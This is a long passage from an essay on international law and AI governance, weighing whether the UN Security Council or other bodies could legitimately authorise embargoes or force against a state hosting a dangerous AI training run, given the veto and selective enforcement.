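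Delay is also a bigger problem with an AI project than with an occupying army. The Council's deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait expired more than five months after the invasion. The delay made the resolution fairer, and the Iraqi army was still in Kuwait when the deadline passed. If a state hosting an AI project expects soldiers in sixty days, it can use that time to finish the model and send copies abroad. A shorter deadline would leave less time for copying, but also less time to find out whether the model is dangerous.

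The coalition might prefer to disable the data centre with a cyberattack. Security Council Report regards cyberattacks as a harder question under Article 42 than under Article 41, and Article 42 refers to action by "air, sea, or land forces". The phrase "all necessary measures" probably still covers a cyberattack, since attacking a computer is a lesser step than the landing it would replace.

### Laws for every state

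All six paragraphs are aimed at one host. The Council has also several times ordered every state to change its own laws.

It did so first in resolution 1373, seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution bound almost every state to several rules on terrorist financing from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by then. It didn't define terrorism, which helped it pass unanimously but also let governments apply it to their political opponents.

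The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, in April 2004. The main treaties on these weapons bind states, and investigators had just uncovered a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan that sold nuclear technology. Under the resolution, every state must refuse support to non-state actors that seek such weapons and make it a crime for them to acquire or use the weapons. States must also account for related materials, secure them, and control their export.

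Many governments objected that fifteen states were legislating for the world. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and their parliaments can usually debate it first. The critics argued that the Charter gave the Council emergency powers over particular crises, whereas these resolutions set general rules with no end date. India complained that the Council was taking on new legislative powers, and Pakistan doubted that a body in which five nuclear-armed states have vetoes should oversee other countries' disarmament.

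The sponsors, led by the United States, replied that terrorists might get a weapon long before states could negotiate a treaty. They also held an open debate in which about fifty governments spoke, and changed the text in response. The final version says that it doesn't alter existing weapons treaties, and it leaves each state to choose its own laws. At China's request, the sponsors removed a passage on intercepting ships. They also assured other members that the resolution didn't authorize force against a state that failed to comply, and that using force would need a new decision.

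These answers are reasonably good on procedure, but their only reply to the objection about consent is that members agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Also, an emergency justifies a rule only while the emergency lasts. The committee that oversees resolution 1540 has a mandate until 2032, but the duties in the resolution have no end date. Repealing them would take a new Council decision, which any permanent member could veto.

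On paper, compliance has been good. All UN members had sent a first report on resolution 1373 within about two years, and by 2022, 185 of the 193 members had reported at least once on resolution 1540. But governments write these reports themselves, and the 1540 committee has no power to inspect. Many poorer states still lack laws on securing biological materials. The Council has never punished a state merely for failing to pass the laws that resolution 1540 requires.

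### A resolution 1540 for AI

A similar resolution on AI might require every government to license large training runs, keep a register of advanced chips, protect models from theft, control exports and report to a committee.

It would need a threshold, because nobody wants to license every laptop. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and averages 40 per cent of that in practice. The training run then takes:

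10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

This is about 2.9 million chip-days. About 32,000 such chips could finish the run in three months, but 1,000 would need nearly eight years. A register of every site with more than 1,000 of these chips would therefore leave out most businesses but still make it impractical to do the whole run in secret at one unregistered site.

The threshold would soon be out of date, because chips get faster, companies can spread a training run over several sites, and better methods let them train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Someone would have to keep lowering the numbers. Any permanent member could veto a change if the Council made it, and any of the fifteen members could block it if a committee decided by consensus.

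Resolution 1540 also fits AI badly because it defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The leading AI developers are private companies, but one with a government licence would arguably be acting under lawful authority. A resolution that copied this definition would stop terrorists and unlicensed firms but let each government approve whatever its own companies wanted to do. To restrain licensed companies, the Council would have to say what a licence must require. There is no AI treaty to borrow those standards from, whereas treaties already existed for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

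### What the Council has done so far

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Indian Express reported that at the first meeting, China compared unchecked AI to a "runaway horse", while the United States warned about censorship and repression.

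South Korea organized a larger debate in September 2025. The United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It* records that Poland's president wanted the Council to lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict. The American delegate said his country totally rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. That December, France, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and security. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that the statement took no direct position on how to govern AI.

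The Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first specifically about the dangers of increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI belongs on the Council's agenda because it spreads knowledge that can be used as a weapon in the cyber, biological and chemical domains. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* said that loss of control over AI also fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate".

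Bengio told the ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that AI companies could slow down if they chose to. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed systems that would let states assess advanced models and verify claims about them. He also suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

The United States then ruled out most of what the draft against the data centre would need. Anews reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". "Superintelligence" is President Trump's preferred word for AI. Kratsios wanted each country to regulate for its own people, and the Council to share good practice instead of building a global regulatory scheme. The American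 position had hardly changed in a year, despite the summer's incidents.

China is less hostile to the UN but no more open to an embargo. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but he also said that every country may choose its own AI products and condemned exclusive technology blocs, according to a Chinese account of his speech, 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). In dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he accuses certain major powers of trying to keep their lead through monopoly. American chip controls target China, so voting for a UN chip embargo would be awkward for it. Russia's delegate said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any talks must proceed by consensus, as 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

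Latvia held another debate on 24 November 2026, on new technology and resolving conflicts. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres asked for common baselines for advanced AI and common methods of verifying risks, with independent oversight. Fu repeated his objection to "technological barriers" and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

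None of these meetings led to a resolution on AI, and as of late November 2026 the Council had never found an AI project to be a threat to the peace. In its March report, Security Council Report blamed divisions, particularly among the permanent members, and called the Council "not yet wired for purpose". It recommended an informal expert group on technology. Such a group first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

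New York University's Center on International Cooperation reaches a similar verdict in *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026). The gaps it lists include the Council's lack of regular access to technical experts, its difficulty in attributing responsibility, and an underdeveloped account of when AI amounts to a threat under Article 39. The Center thinks the permanent members don't agree enough to create a dedicated body, and that the Council lacks political will more than machinery. The point about political will seems right for Article 39, since the Council has never needed a settled doctrine to call something a threat.

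Amodei's narrow ban has the best chance, because it conflicts least with what the permanent members have said. Fu called for action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and the United States and Russia both want national laws, which resolution 1540 relies on. Part of the ban may already exist. Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw helping a non-state actor make a biological weapon, whatever tools the helper uses. Its export rules also cover technology that could be used to design such weapons, if that technology is on a state's own control list. A government that listed the most capable models could therefore argue that the resolution already obliges it to control their export. Export controls would not stop a licensed company from training a dangerous model in its own country.

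## Which AI projects would the veto protect?

The veto would protect nearly all of the most capable AI projects. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* republishes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and independent work into one score. At the end of October 2026 it listed 89 entries, counting each model's settings separately. Companies based in the United States, China or France made 87 of them, including the top 70. The other two came from the United Arab Emirates and Canada.

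### Where the leading developers are

Three American companies led the list. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.0. The best French one, Mistral's Large 4, scored 26.0.

The order changes every few weeks, but the United States and China stay at the top. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six companies with a model above 50 on an older version of the index, four of them American and two Chinese. Google wasn't among them, but it ranked first by late October. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and by 14 at most. Poleg's chart, based on Epoch's database, attributes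 nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models to these two countries.

Britain and Russia have no scored model on the list. But Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, has its headquarters in London, so a draft resolution against it would probably face a British veto as well as an American one.

### The strongest projects elsewhere

South Korea has the best claim to third place, behind the United States and China. It released five notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its government runs a competition to build a national model, and three teams remain, according to Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

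One of them, LG AI Research, released K-EXAONE 2.5 in November. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the model matches two Chinese models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z AI's GLM-5.3, at planning and carrying out tasks with software tools. Versions of those two score about 32 on the LLMBase list, a little over half of Gemini's score. LG hopes to reach the frontier by January 2027, but a Korean vice minister quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* said that the gap had widened since April. The government now plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, in a separate frontier project. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) says that most of the money would pay for 10,000 Nvidia chips.

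The Emirati model on the list, K2 Horizon, scored 17.8. It comes from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of a state-backed university in Abu Dhabi. Canada's entry, Command A+, scored only 6.2. Its maker, Cohere, focuses on systems that companies can run privately, as Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) explains.

India is further behind. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) ranked countries by their best model in August and put India ninth of eleven, behind the United States, China, South Korea, Singapore, France, Canada, Spain and the Emirates. India's best model roughly matched the world's best from two years earlier. Japan and Israel must rank below India or have no model in the comparison.

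But a ranking of released models can miss a secret project. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, said at the start that it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

Each of these countries has a friend among the five permanent members. The United States has treaty alliances with South Korea, Japan, Canada and Spain, and has vetoed many draft resolutions on Israel's behalf. The United Arab Emirates has long hosted American and French forces, and Singapore lets American warships use its naval base. India belongs to no alliance, but the Soviet Union vetoed three drafts on its behalf during its war with Pakistan in December 1971. So it is hard to name a capable AI project in a state that no permanent member would have reason to protect.

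A permanent member may still choose not to veto a resolution against an ally. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, yet it voted for every round of nuclear sanctions between 2006 and 2017. The United States might likewise let through a resolution against an ally if it feared that ally's AI project.

The United States would more probably deal with the ally privately. In the 1970s American pressure made South Korea give up a plan to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs. Today, although the American veto would shield South Korea from the Council, the United States could still delay the Korean frontier project by refusing export licences for the 10,000 chips.

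### Five cases

The likely votes in this table are forecasts based on how the five have used the veto and what they have said about AI.

| Where the project is | Likely vote | What enforcement could reach | What remains of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a veto-holding state, such as Google's or Moonshot's | The host vetoes, or nobody proposes a draft | Nothing through the Council | Almost all of it, including the most capable models |
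| In a close ally of one, such as South Korea | The protector vetoes, unless it shares the fear | Nothing through the Council, though the protector can withhold chips | Whatever the protector tolerates |
| In a state that no veto-holder protects, such as the host in the opening example | An embargo could pass with abstentions; force is less likely | Chips, suppliers, bank accounts and network connections | Copies of the model, and every project elsewhere |
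| Run by a company across borders, such as IFM's | A veto if the draft covers offices in a veto-holding state | Sites and assets in the other states | Staff, code and rented computing power in the protected states |
| Spread as openly released weights, such as K2 Horizon | A veto if the developer has a protector; otherwise an order to remove the files might pass | The main download sites and later versions | Every copy that someone has already downloaded |

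The first row is the least uncertain. A permanent member may vote on, and so veto, coercion against itself. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that the American representative told the Council in September that there was "not a reason to pause" further development of frontier AI. The Council is therefore least able to use its powers against the projects with the most capable models.

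IFM is a possible example of the fourth case. It has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to the technology site tbreak, and the American office is a research lab whose director explained the new models to The National (2026). An order to freeze the institute's assets everywhere would apply in California and Paris, so the American and French governments might veto it. A resolution's sponsor might get their consent by naming only the Abu Dhabi site, but the institute could then continue the project by moving its next training run to the United States or France.

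Open weights, a model's published parameters, are even harder to control because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help. In September 2026 MBZUAI (2026), the university behind IFM, announced six K2 Horizon models and released the weights, code, training data and methods for all of them. The largest has 375 billion parameters, which take up about 375 gigabytes. Its download page, IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, includes a command for running it on eight chips.

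Even a far stricter regime than the Council has ever discussed would have trouble with that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs of more than 10^24 operations and barring anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of that size, so the chip limit would work well against large-scale training. But eight H100s have enough memory to hold the largest K2 Horizon model, so someone who had already downloaded it could keep using it without breaking the limit.

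### Is some enforcement better than none?

Critics regard a rule as domination if its makers escape it. The governments most able to enforce a ban on dangerous models also host companies that are building even more capable ones. According to the Stimson Center, Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism" at the Council's 2025 debate on AI, and Algeria said that Africa must not become a "lab rat" for new technologies. They weren't talking about embargoes, but if the Council's first AI embargo targeted Africa's first capable project, many people would take it as proof that they had been right.

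The host of a dangerous project is a victim of domination, but it also exposes others to domination. A company whose model could help someone release a pathogen has power over people in every country, and most of them have no more control over the company than the host has over the Council. Someone who objects to unaccountable power should also object to the company's power, including when the company is American or Chinese.

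Stopping some dangerous projects is often better than stopping none, as defenders of selective enforcement argue, but it doesn't reduce the danger if the exempt projects are just as dangerous and take over the work of those stopped. A harbour master who inspects every ship except his brothers' will keep some leaking ships from sailing. But if his brothers' ships leak just as badly and take on the passengers of every ship he detains, he prevents no drownings and enriches his family.

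So the two sides disagree partly about a matter of fact, namely whether enforcement would lower the total risk or only remove the leaders' competitors. Suppose there are four protected projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and an unprotected newcomer with a 2 per cent chance. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is:

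1 − 0.95^4 × 0.98 = 20.2 per cent

Stopping the newcomer lowers the total chance of a catastrophe to 18.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how little a selective ban may achieve when the protected projects carry most of the risk. If the ban led each of the four protected projects to take more risk, raising its chance of causing a catastrophe from 5 to about 5.5 per cent, the gain would disappear. But if a reckless newcomer had a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping it would lower the total from 34.8 to 18.5 per cent. It would be hard to oppose the ban just because the Council had left the other four alone.

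A chip embargo could easily make the leaders take more risk. If the Council forbade Nvidia to sell 10,000 chips to a newcomer, Nvidia would sell them to somebody else, and its largest customers include the American companies that train or host the leading models. The newcomer's engineers might also move to those companies. The embargo could make the leaders take less risk if they were cutting corners because they feared the newcomer, but they probably don't much fear a project two years behind them.

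The answer also depends on the kind of danger. If the fear is that people will lose control of an AI system, the most capable systems are the most likely source, and those are in veto-holding states. Stopping a weaker newcomer would then do little to reduce the danger while the leading projects continue.

It would matter much more if the leaders had stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. With both countries paused, most of the remaining danger would come from that newcomer, and the states enforcing the pause would be obeying it themselves.

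If the fear is that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, as in the opening example, a weaker model can matter even while the leaders keep developing theirs. A terrorist only needs a model that is good enough and will answer. A company two years behind the frontier with no safeguards could therefore add more risk than a leader with good ones.

But it adds little if the terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z AI's GLM-5.3, score well above K2 Horizon. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, Moonshot planned to make Kimi K3.1 Pro free to download in early November. China could veto action against any of the three. On those overall scores, an embargo against K2 Horizon's makers would leave a terrorist with better models than the one it targeted. But a general score is a poor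 guide to what a model knows about pathogens, so a sponsor would need to compare the models on that knowledge.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best precedent for a rule with exempt states. It recognizes only the five permanent members of the Council as nuclear powers and requires all other parties to do without nuclear weapons. India refused to sign, and one of its leading politicians, Jaswant Singh, later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". But nearly every other state joined. In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, they got access to civil nuclear technology and a promise, badly kept, that the five would negotiate on disarmament.

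The treaty also has a clearer effect on total risk, because each additional nuclear state is another government that could start a nuclear war, whatever the first five do. The host in the opening example was offered no bargain, and stopping its project may not make anyone safer if a protected company releases a similar model a month later.

So selectivity doesn't automatically defeat the case for coercion. If a newcomer is much more dangerous than the projects the veto protects, and would give people dangerous abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, the host can't justify continuing by pointing out that others have escaped coercion. If the newcomer is merely another competitor, the critics are right, because the Council would be burdening the host without making others safer. The sponsors should have to show which of these is true, because they chose the target and may profit from the choice.

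Some critics would object that, on Pettit's view of freedom, a Council that stopped only the right projects would still dominate the states it stopped. That seems to describe the relationship correctly. But such domination is a reason to reform the Council, and people who might die in an epidemic can't reasonably be asked to wait for the reform.

### When the judges want the newcomer gone

Whether a newcomer is unusually dangerous is exactly what the Council's vote would ideally tell everyone else. In the earlier calculation, a rival's approval raised the probability of a real threat from 0.5 to 0.89, because the rival rarely approved action against a false alarm. The permanent members might be less careful about an AI project that threatened to take customers from both American and Chinese companies. Suppose one of them approves action against 95 per cent of real threats and 60 per cent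 of false alarms. Its approval then gives:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 0.61

A second approval from a power with the same interest may add no evidence. If all five permanent members vote alike for the same reason, their approvals provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.61. A citizen who mistook them for five independent judges would calculate 0.95^5 / (0.95^5 + 0.60^5), or 0.91. Although the United States and China agree on so little, their agreement should impress people much less when both would gain from the result.

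But if even powers that wanted the newcomer gone refused to act against it, the probability of a real threat would fall to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11.

Permanent members won't always share this interest. South Korea wants its frontier project to compete with Chinese open-source models, and it plans to use American chips. China would therefore have a commercial reason to approve an embargo, while the United States would lose a customer. An American vote for the embargo would be strong evidence that the project was dangerous, while a Chinese vote for it would be weak evidence. The 0.61 figure applies best to a newcomer that both countries want gone, such as one that used neither country's chips and gave its models away.

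An independent technical finding would do most to restore the signal. Suppose a laboratory that no interested government controls tests the model, and that it reports danger in 90 per cent of cases where the threat is real and in 10 per cent where it isn't. A finding of danger raises the probability that the threat is real from 0.50 to 0.90. Approval by the five permanent members raises it only to 0.93, even if their judgment is independent of the laboratory's. If they simply follow the laboratory, their votes add legal permission but no evidence.

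The laboratory would need access to the model, and the host might refuse. A refusal would be only weak evidence of danger, because a host with a harmless model also has trade secrets to protect. The host would have less excuse to refuse if it could choose some of the testers and the testers published their methods.

Approval by states with nothing to gain would also be evidence that a threat is real. Suppose such a state approves action against 80 per cent of real threats and 20 per cent of false alarms. If it joined the five in approving action, the probability would rise from 0.61 to 0.86. Approval by a second independent state would raise it to 0.96.

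Such states can be hard to find. American aid to elected members rises while they sit on the Council, so some of them have something to gain. A government with no AI experts of its own may also have to rely on the sponsor's briefing, and its vote would then mostly reflect the sponsor's opinion. We could learn more from the votes of the host's friends and customers. A government whose hospitals used the newcomer's free models would lose access to later versions by voting for an embargo, so it would have a good reason to check the evidence first.

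The sponsors could also make their votes more informative by submitting their own companies' models to the same test and publishing the results. A government would be less tempted to set a standard that harmless models fail if it knew the results could embarrass its own companies. If this reduced the share of false alarms it approved from 60 to 20 per cent, its approval would raise the probability that a threat was real to 0.83 instead of 0.61. Publishing the results would also answer part of the complaint about domination. The sponsors could still veto enforcement against themselves, but everyone would know which of their companies' models had failed.

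## Could another body authorize such measures with a better claim?

The veto protects nearly all of the leading AI projects, so people who fear those projects have reason to look for another body to authorize measures against them. A better body would give more people a say, exempt fewer states, act in time and be able to enforce its decisions, but no candidate does all four.

Suppose several governments suspect the host in the opening example of a dangerous training run that will finish in ninety days. The table compares how the Security Council and the main alternatives could respond.

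| Who decides | Who has a say | Who is exempt | How fast it can act | Whether it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Security Council today | Fifteen states, five with a veto | The five and any state they protect | Days if the five agree, otherwise never | It can bind every UN member, but needs volunteers to fight |
| The Council with a restrained veto | The same fifteen | Fewer states, if the restraint covered AI | The same | The same |
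| The General Assembly | All 193 members equally | Nobody | About a week | No, it can only recommend |
| A coalition of democracies | Its members | Its members, in practice | Only after the Council has refused | It controls most of the chip supply, but has no legal power to permit an attack |
| The host, by consenting in advance | The host and the states it chooses | Every state that doesn't sign | At once | Yes, until the host withdraws its consent |
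| A treaty led by the United States and China | Mainly those two | Nobody on paper | Days | Yes, but it can't make force against outsiders lawful |
| A treaty enforced only among its members | All its members | Every state that stays out | As fast as the host's own police | On members, with trade pressure on the rest |

### Restraining the veto

The smallest change would keep the Council and persuade its five permanent members to veto less. In 2013 France's foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, proposed that the five voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Under his proposal, fifty UN members could ask the Secretary-General to determine whether such crimes were taking place. Mexico later joined France in promoting the idea, and by July 2021, 103 member states supported it (Trahan 2022, *Why the Veto Power Is Not Unlimited*).

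In 2015, a group of smaller states called ACT (Accountability, Coherence and Transparency) wrote a code of conduct. Signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The code had 122 signatories by April 2021. France and Britain are the only permanent members that support it, and neither has cast a veto since 1989.

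The training run falls outside both pledges because they cover only atrocities. Governments could write a similar pledge for dangerous AI, but Fabius's proposal made an exception for a permanent member's vital national interests. The United States and China would surely count their leading AI companies among those interests.

The General Assembly's rule that it must debate every veto covers all subjects, including AI. Liechtenstein proposed the rule, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in April 2022 as resolution 76/262. A permanent member that blocked action on the training run would have to hear other governments criticize it in public, but it wouldn't have to change its vote.

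Trahan argues that pledges are unnecessary in atrocity cases because existing law already limits the veto. She has three arguments:

1. The bans on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes are peremptory norms, which rank above the Charter. A permanent member therefore may not use a Charter power to facilitate these crimes.
2. Article 24(2) requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles. A single member can't have more power than the Council it sits on, so the same limit applies to its veto.
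3. All five have joined the Genocide Convention and the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and they don't stop being parties when they vote. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk.

The main reply is that the Charter gives the five permanent members a vote and attaches no conditions to it. The jurist Hans Kelsen went further in 1951, arguing that the Council itself need not follow international law when it restores peace. Trahan thinks later scholarship and court decisions have refuted him, and the Tadić judgment supports her view that the Council as a whole is subject to legal limits. It is less clear that those limits apply to a single member's vote. A rule that a committee must act for the good of the club doesn't obviously make it unlawful for a member to vote against a good proposal.

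The third argument seems the strongest. Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those in other treaties, but the Charter never obliges a member to cast a veto, so a permanent member can't easily use the article to excuse a veto that breaches the Genocide Convention. The member could still argue that the draft resolution would have made matters worse. Proving bad faith would be hard if the draft authorized a war, but much easier if it only allowed food deliveries.

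Trahan suggests that the General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Diplomats told her they worried that the opinion wouldn't be binding, that it might be unfavorable, and that asking for it could damage relations with a permanent member. Some also complained of "initiative fatigue". A harder problem is that, even if the court agreed with her, there is no rule that a draft defeated by an unlawful veto counts as adopted, though the state that cast the veto might be responsible for a breach.

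Her argument wouldn't apply to the training run unless someone were building the model to commit an atrocity. A weaker veto also wouldn't make anyone willing to land soldiers in California. Johnstone, in *Revitalising UN Collective Security*, points out that the United States and its allies could have fought for Ukraine under Article 51 whatever Russia did in the Council. The prospect of war with a nuclear power held them back.

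### Enlarging the Council

Enlargement could give more people a say, but governments disagree about whom to add. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan (the G4) want a Council of 25 or 26 members. Zerkalo.az's *Совет Безопасности после 1945 года* explains that their plan includes six new permanent seats, two of them for Africa, and postpones for fifteen years a decision on whether the new members get a veto. Italy, Pakistan, Mexico, South Korea and others oppose any new permanent seats, because these would create another privileged group, and would instead add elected seats with longer or renewable terms. African governments presented their own model in 2026, which includes the veto they have long demanded.

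India said in October that permanent members without a veto would be "second-class" (Daily Pioneer, *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be “second-class”*). It has also complained that seventeen rounds of talks have produced nothing concrete (Pandey, *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*).

China and Russia, two of the permanent members, are in no hurry to reform the Council. China's ambassador told the Assembly in October that negotiating from a draft text or setting deadlines would only deepen the disputes, according to Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). He spoke more warmly of rotating regional seats. Russia wants more seats for Africa, Asia and Latin America but no additional ones for Western countries. A Russian deputy foreign minister quoted in Sputnik's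 *俄外交部：联合国安理会改革问题将于12月谈判中讨论* (2026) expects the next round of talks in December and says no plan has broad support.

If the new members did get vetoes, the Council would be fairer between regions and much less able to act. Suppose that each veto-holder would let an embargo on the host pass with a probability of 0.8, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody vetoes it is:

With five vetoes: 0.8^5 = 33 per cent

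With eleven vetoes: 0.8^11 = 9 per cent

Governments don't decide independently, so the true fall would probably be smaller. But each new veto would also exempt another country's AI projects, so India, Germany and Japan could all protect their own companies. Adding members without vetoes would avoid both problems, though the current five would keep their exemption.

### The General Assembly

The General Assembly gives every state a vote and exempts nobody. In November 1950, after the Soviet delegate returned to the Council and began vetoing drafts on Korea, the United States persuaded the Assembly to adopt the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. Under it, if disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly will take up the matter at once and may recommend collective measures. Nine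 members of the Council, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

The procedure can be quick. In February 2022, two days after Russia vetoed the draft on its invasion of Ukraine, the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly over Russia's objection. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. In the training run case, a vote that fast would leave nearly twelve weeks before the model was finished.

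There is a precedent for a technology embargo on a great power. In May 1951, after China entered the Korean War, the General Assembly recommended that all states stop sending arms, oil and other strategic materials to areas controlled by the Chinese and North Korean authorities. A similar recommendation today could cover chips and computing services, and could target a project in the United States or China as easily as one in a small state.

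But members may ignore a recommendation, as Russia ignored the demand to withdraw. In the Suez crisis of 1956, by contrast, Britain and France pulled out of Egypt within two months after the Assembly called for a ceasefire and set up a peacekeeping force. They left largely because the United States, which supported the Assembly, refused to help them through a run on the pound. A handful of chip-exporting states would decide whether an AI embargo worked, and they could stop their exports without an Assembly vote.

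The Assembly also has a weak claim to permit force. Its 1950 resolution mentions armed force only in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a training run is at most a threat to the peace. In 1962 the International Court of Justice accepted that the Assembly could set up peacekeeping operations with the host's consent, but reserved coercive action for the Council. So if the Assembly recommended that a coalition seize the chips, the coalition would have strong political support but probably no new legal right to do it.

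Voting by state also means that the 129 least populous members, with less than a tenth of the world's population, can form the two-thirds majority the Assembly needs to decide important questions. Even so, a large Assembly majority would be better evidence of what the world thinks than a Council vote, because it would include many governments with no AI company to protect.

### Answering for the evidence afterwards

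Buchanan and Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) deals with attacks on threats that are not yet imminent. They wrote it soon after the invasion of Iraq, and most of the rules they propose are meant to penalize governments for bad evidence. States that want to attack would first have to sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. They would then have to present their evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge the attack afterwards.

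That body would check whether the attackers had told the truth and used proportionate force. It would also examine the states that had opposed them. Either side could face sanctions, depending on the findings. If the Council blocked the attack, the states proposing it could take their case to a coalition of democracies with its own accountability rules.

A powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit the money in advance, as the United States and Iran did in the 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis. A small calculation shows how a deposit could work. Suppose a government would gain $10 billion from shutting down the host's company even if the model were harmless, and privately thinks that there is an 80 per cent chance that it is. The government loses its deposit, *D*, if reviewers find the model harmless. The scheme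 deters it when:

0.8 × *D* > $10 billion, so *D* > $12.5 billion

A government that thought the chance was only 20 per cent would expect to lose $2.5 billion of that deposit and would still have reason to go ahead. The deposit therefore deters sponsors who doubt their own evidence more than it deters those who believe theirs, provided the reviewers are usually right.

Such a review may work better for AI than for most threats. If a coalition destroys an army that was preparing to attack, nobody can later observe whether it would have attacked. But soldiers who seize a data centre can copy the model, and reviewers can test whether it helps people make a pathogen, though not whether anyone would have used it that way. Reviewers could also learn little about a raid that a veto had prevented, unless the model later caused a disaster. The scheme would therefore hold those who carried out raids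 to account much more reliably than those who opposed them.

A permanent member could veto the review itself. Buchanan and Keohane borrow a solution from Franck, in which the Council decides in advance that votes on the review are procedural. This would prevent a double veto, but all five permanent members would first have to agree to it, and a member that expected to launch attacks would have little reason to agree.

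*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) replies to the proposal, which also appeared in *Ethics & International Affairs*. It argues that a justification for a preventive attack must show how the target can be morally liable to attack when its aggression is expected rather than actual, and that Buchanan and Keohane don't show this.

The objection is serious because accountability only improves the attackers' behaviour. If a coalition shoots a guard, paying compensation afterwards does not undo the shooting. The host in the example may not be planning aggression, since the fear is that somebody else will misuse the model.

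But people can sometimes become liable to limited force before they do any harm. If a man knowingly stores unstable explosives in a block of flats, the police may break down his door and remove them, even if he doesn't mean to hurt anyone. A company that knew its model was dangerous and kept training it would be in a similar position. This reasoning supports taking the company's chips much better than killing the people who guard them, and it doesn't apply to a company that had good reason to think its model was safe.

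### Democracies and advance consent

By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had grown sceptical of a democratic coalition, at least for humanitarian wars. They thought democracies would judge somewhat better than the Council because they have a free press and a stronger commitment to human rights. But democratic leaders answer to their voters for harm to those voters, not for harm to foreigners. China and Russia would probably see the coalition as a military alliance against them. One draft treaty for such a "concert of democracies" obliged its members not to use force against each other, so they could have authorized force against others without being subject to it themselves.

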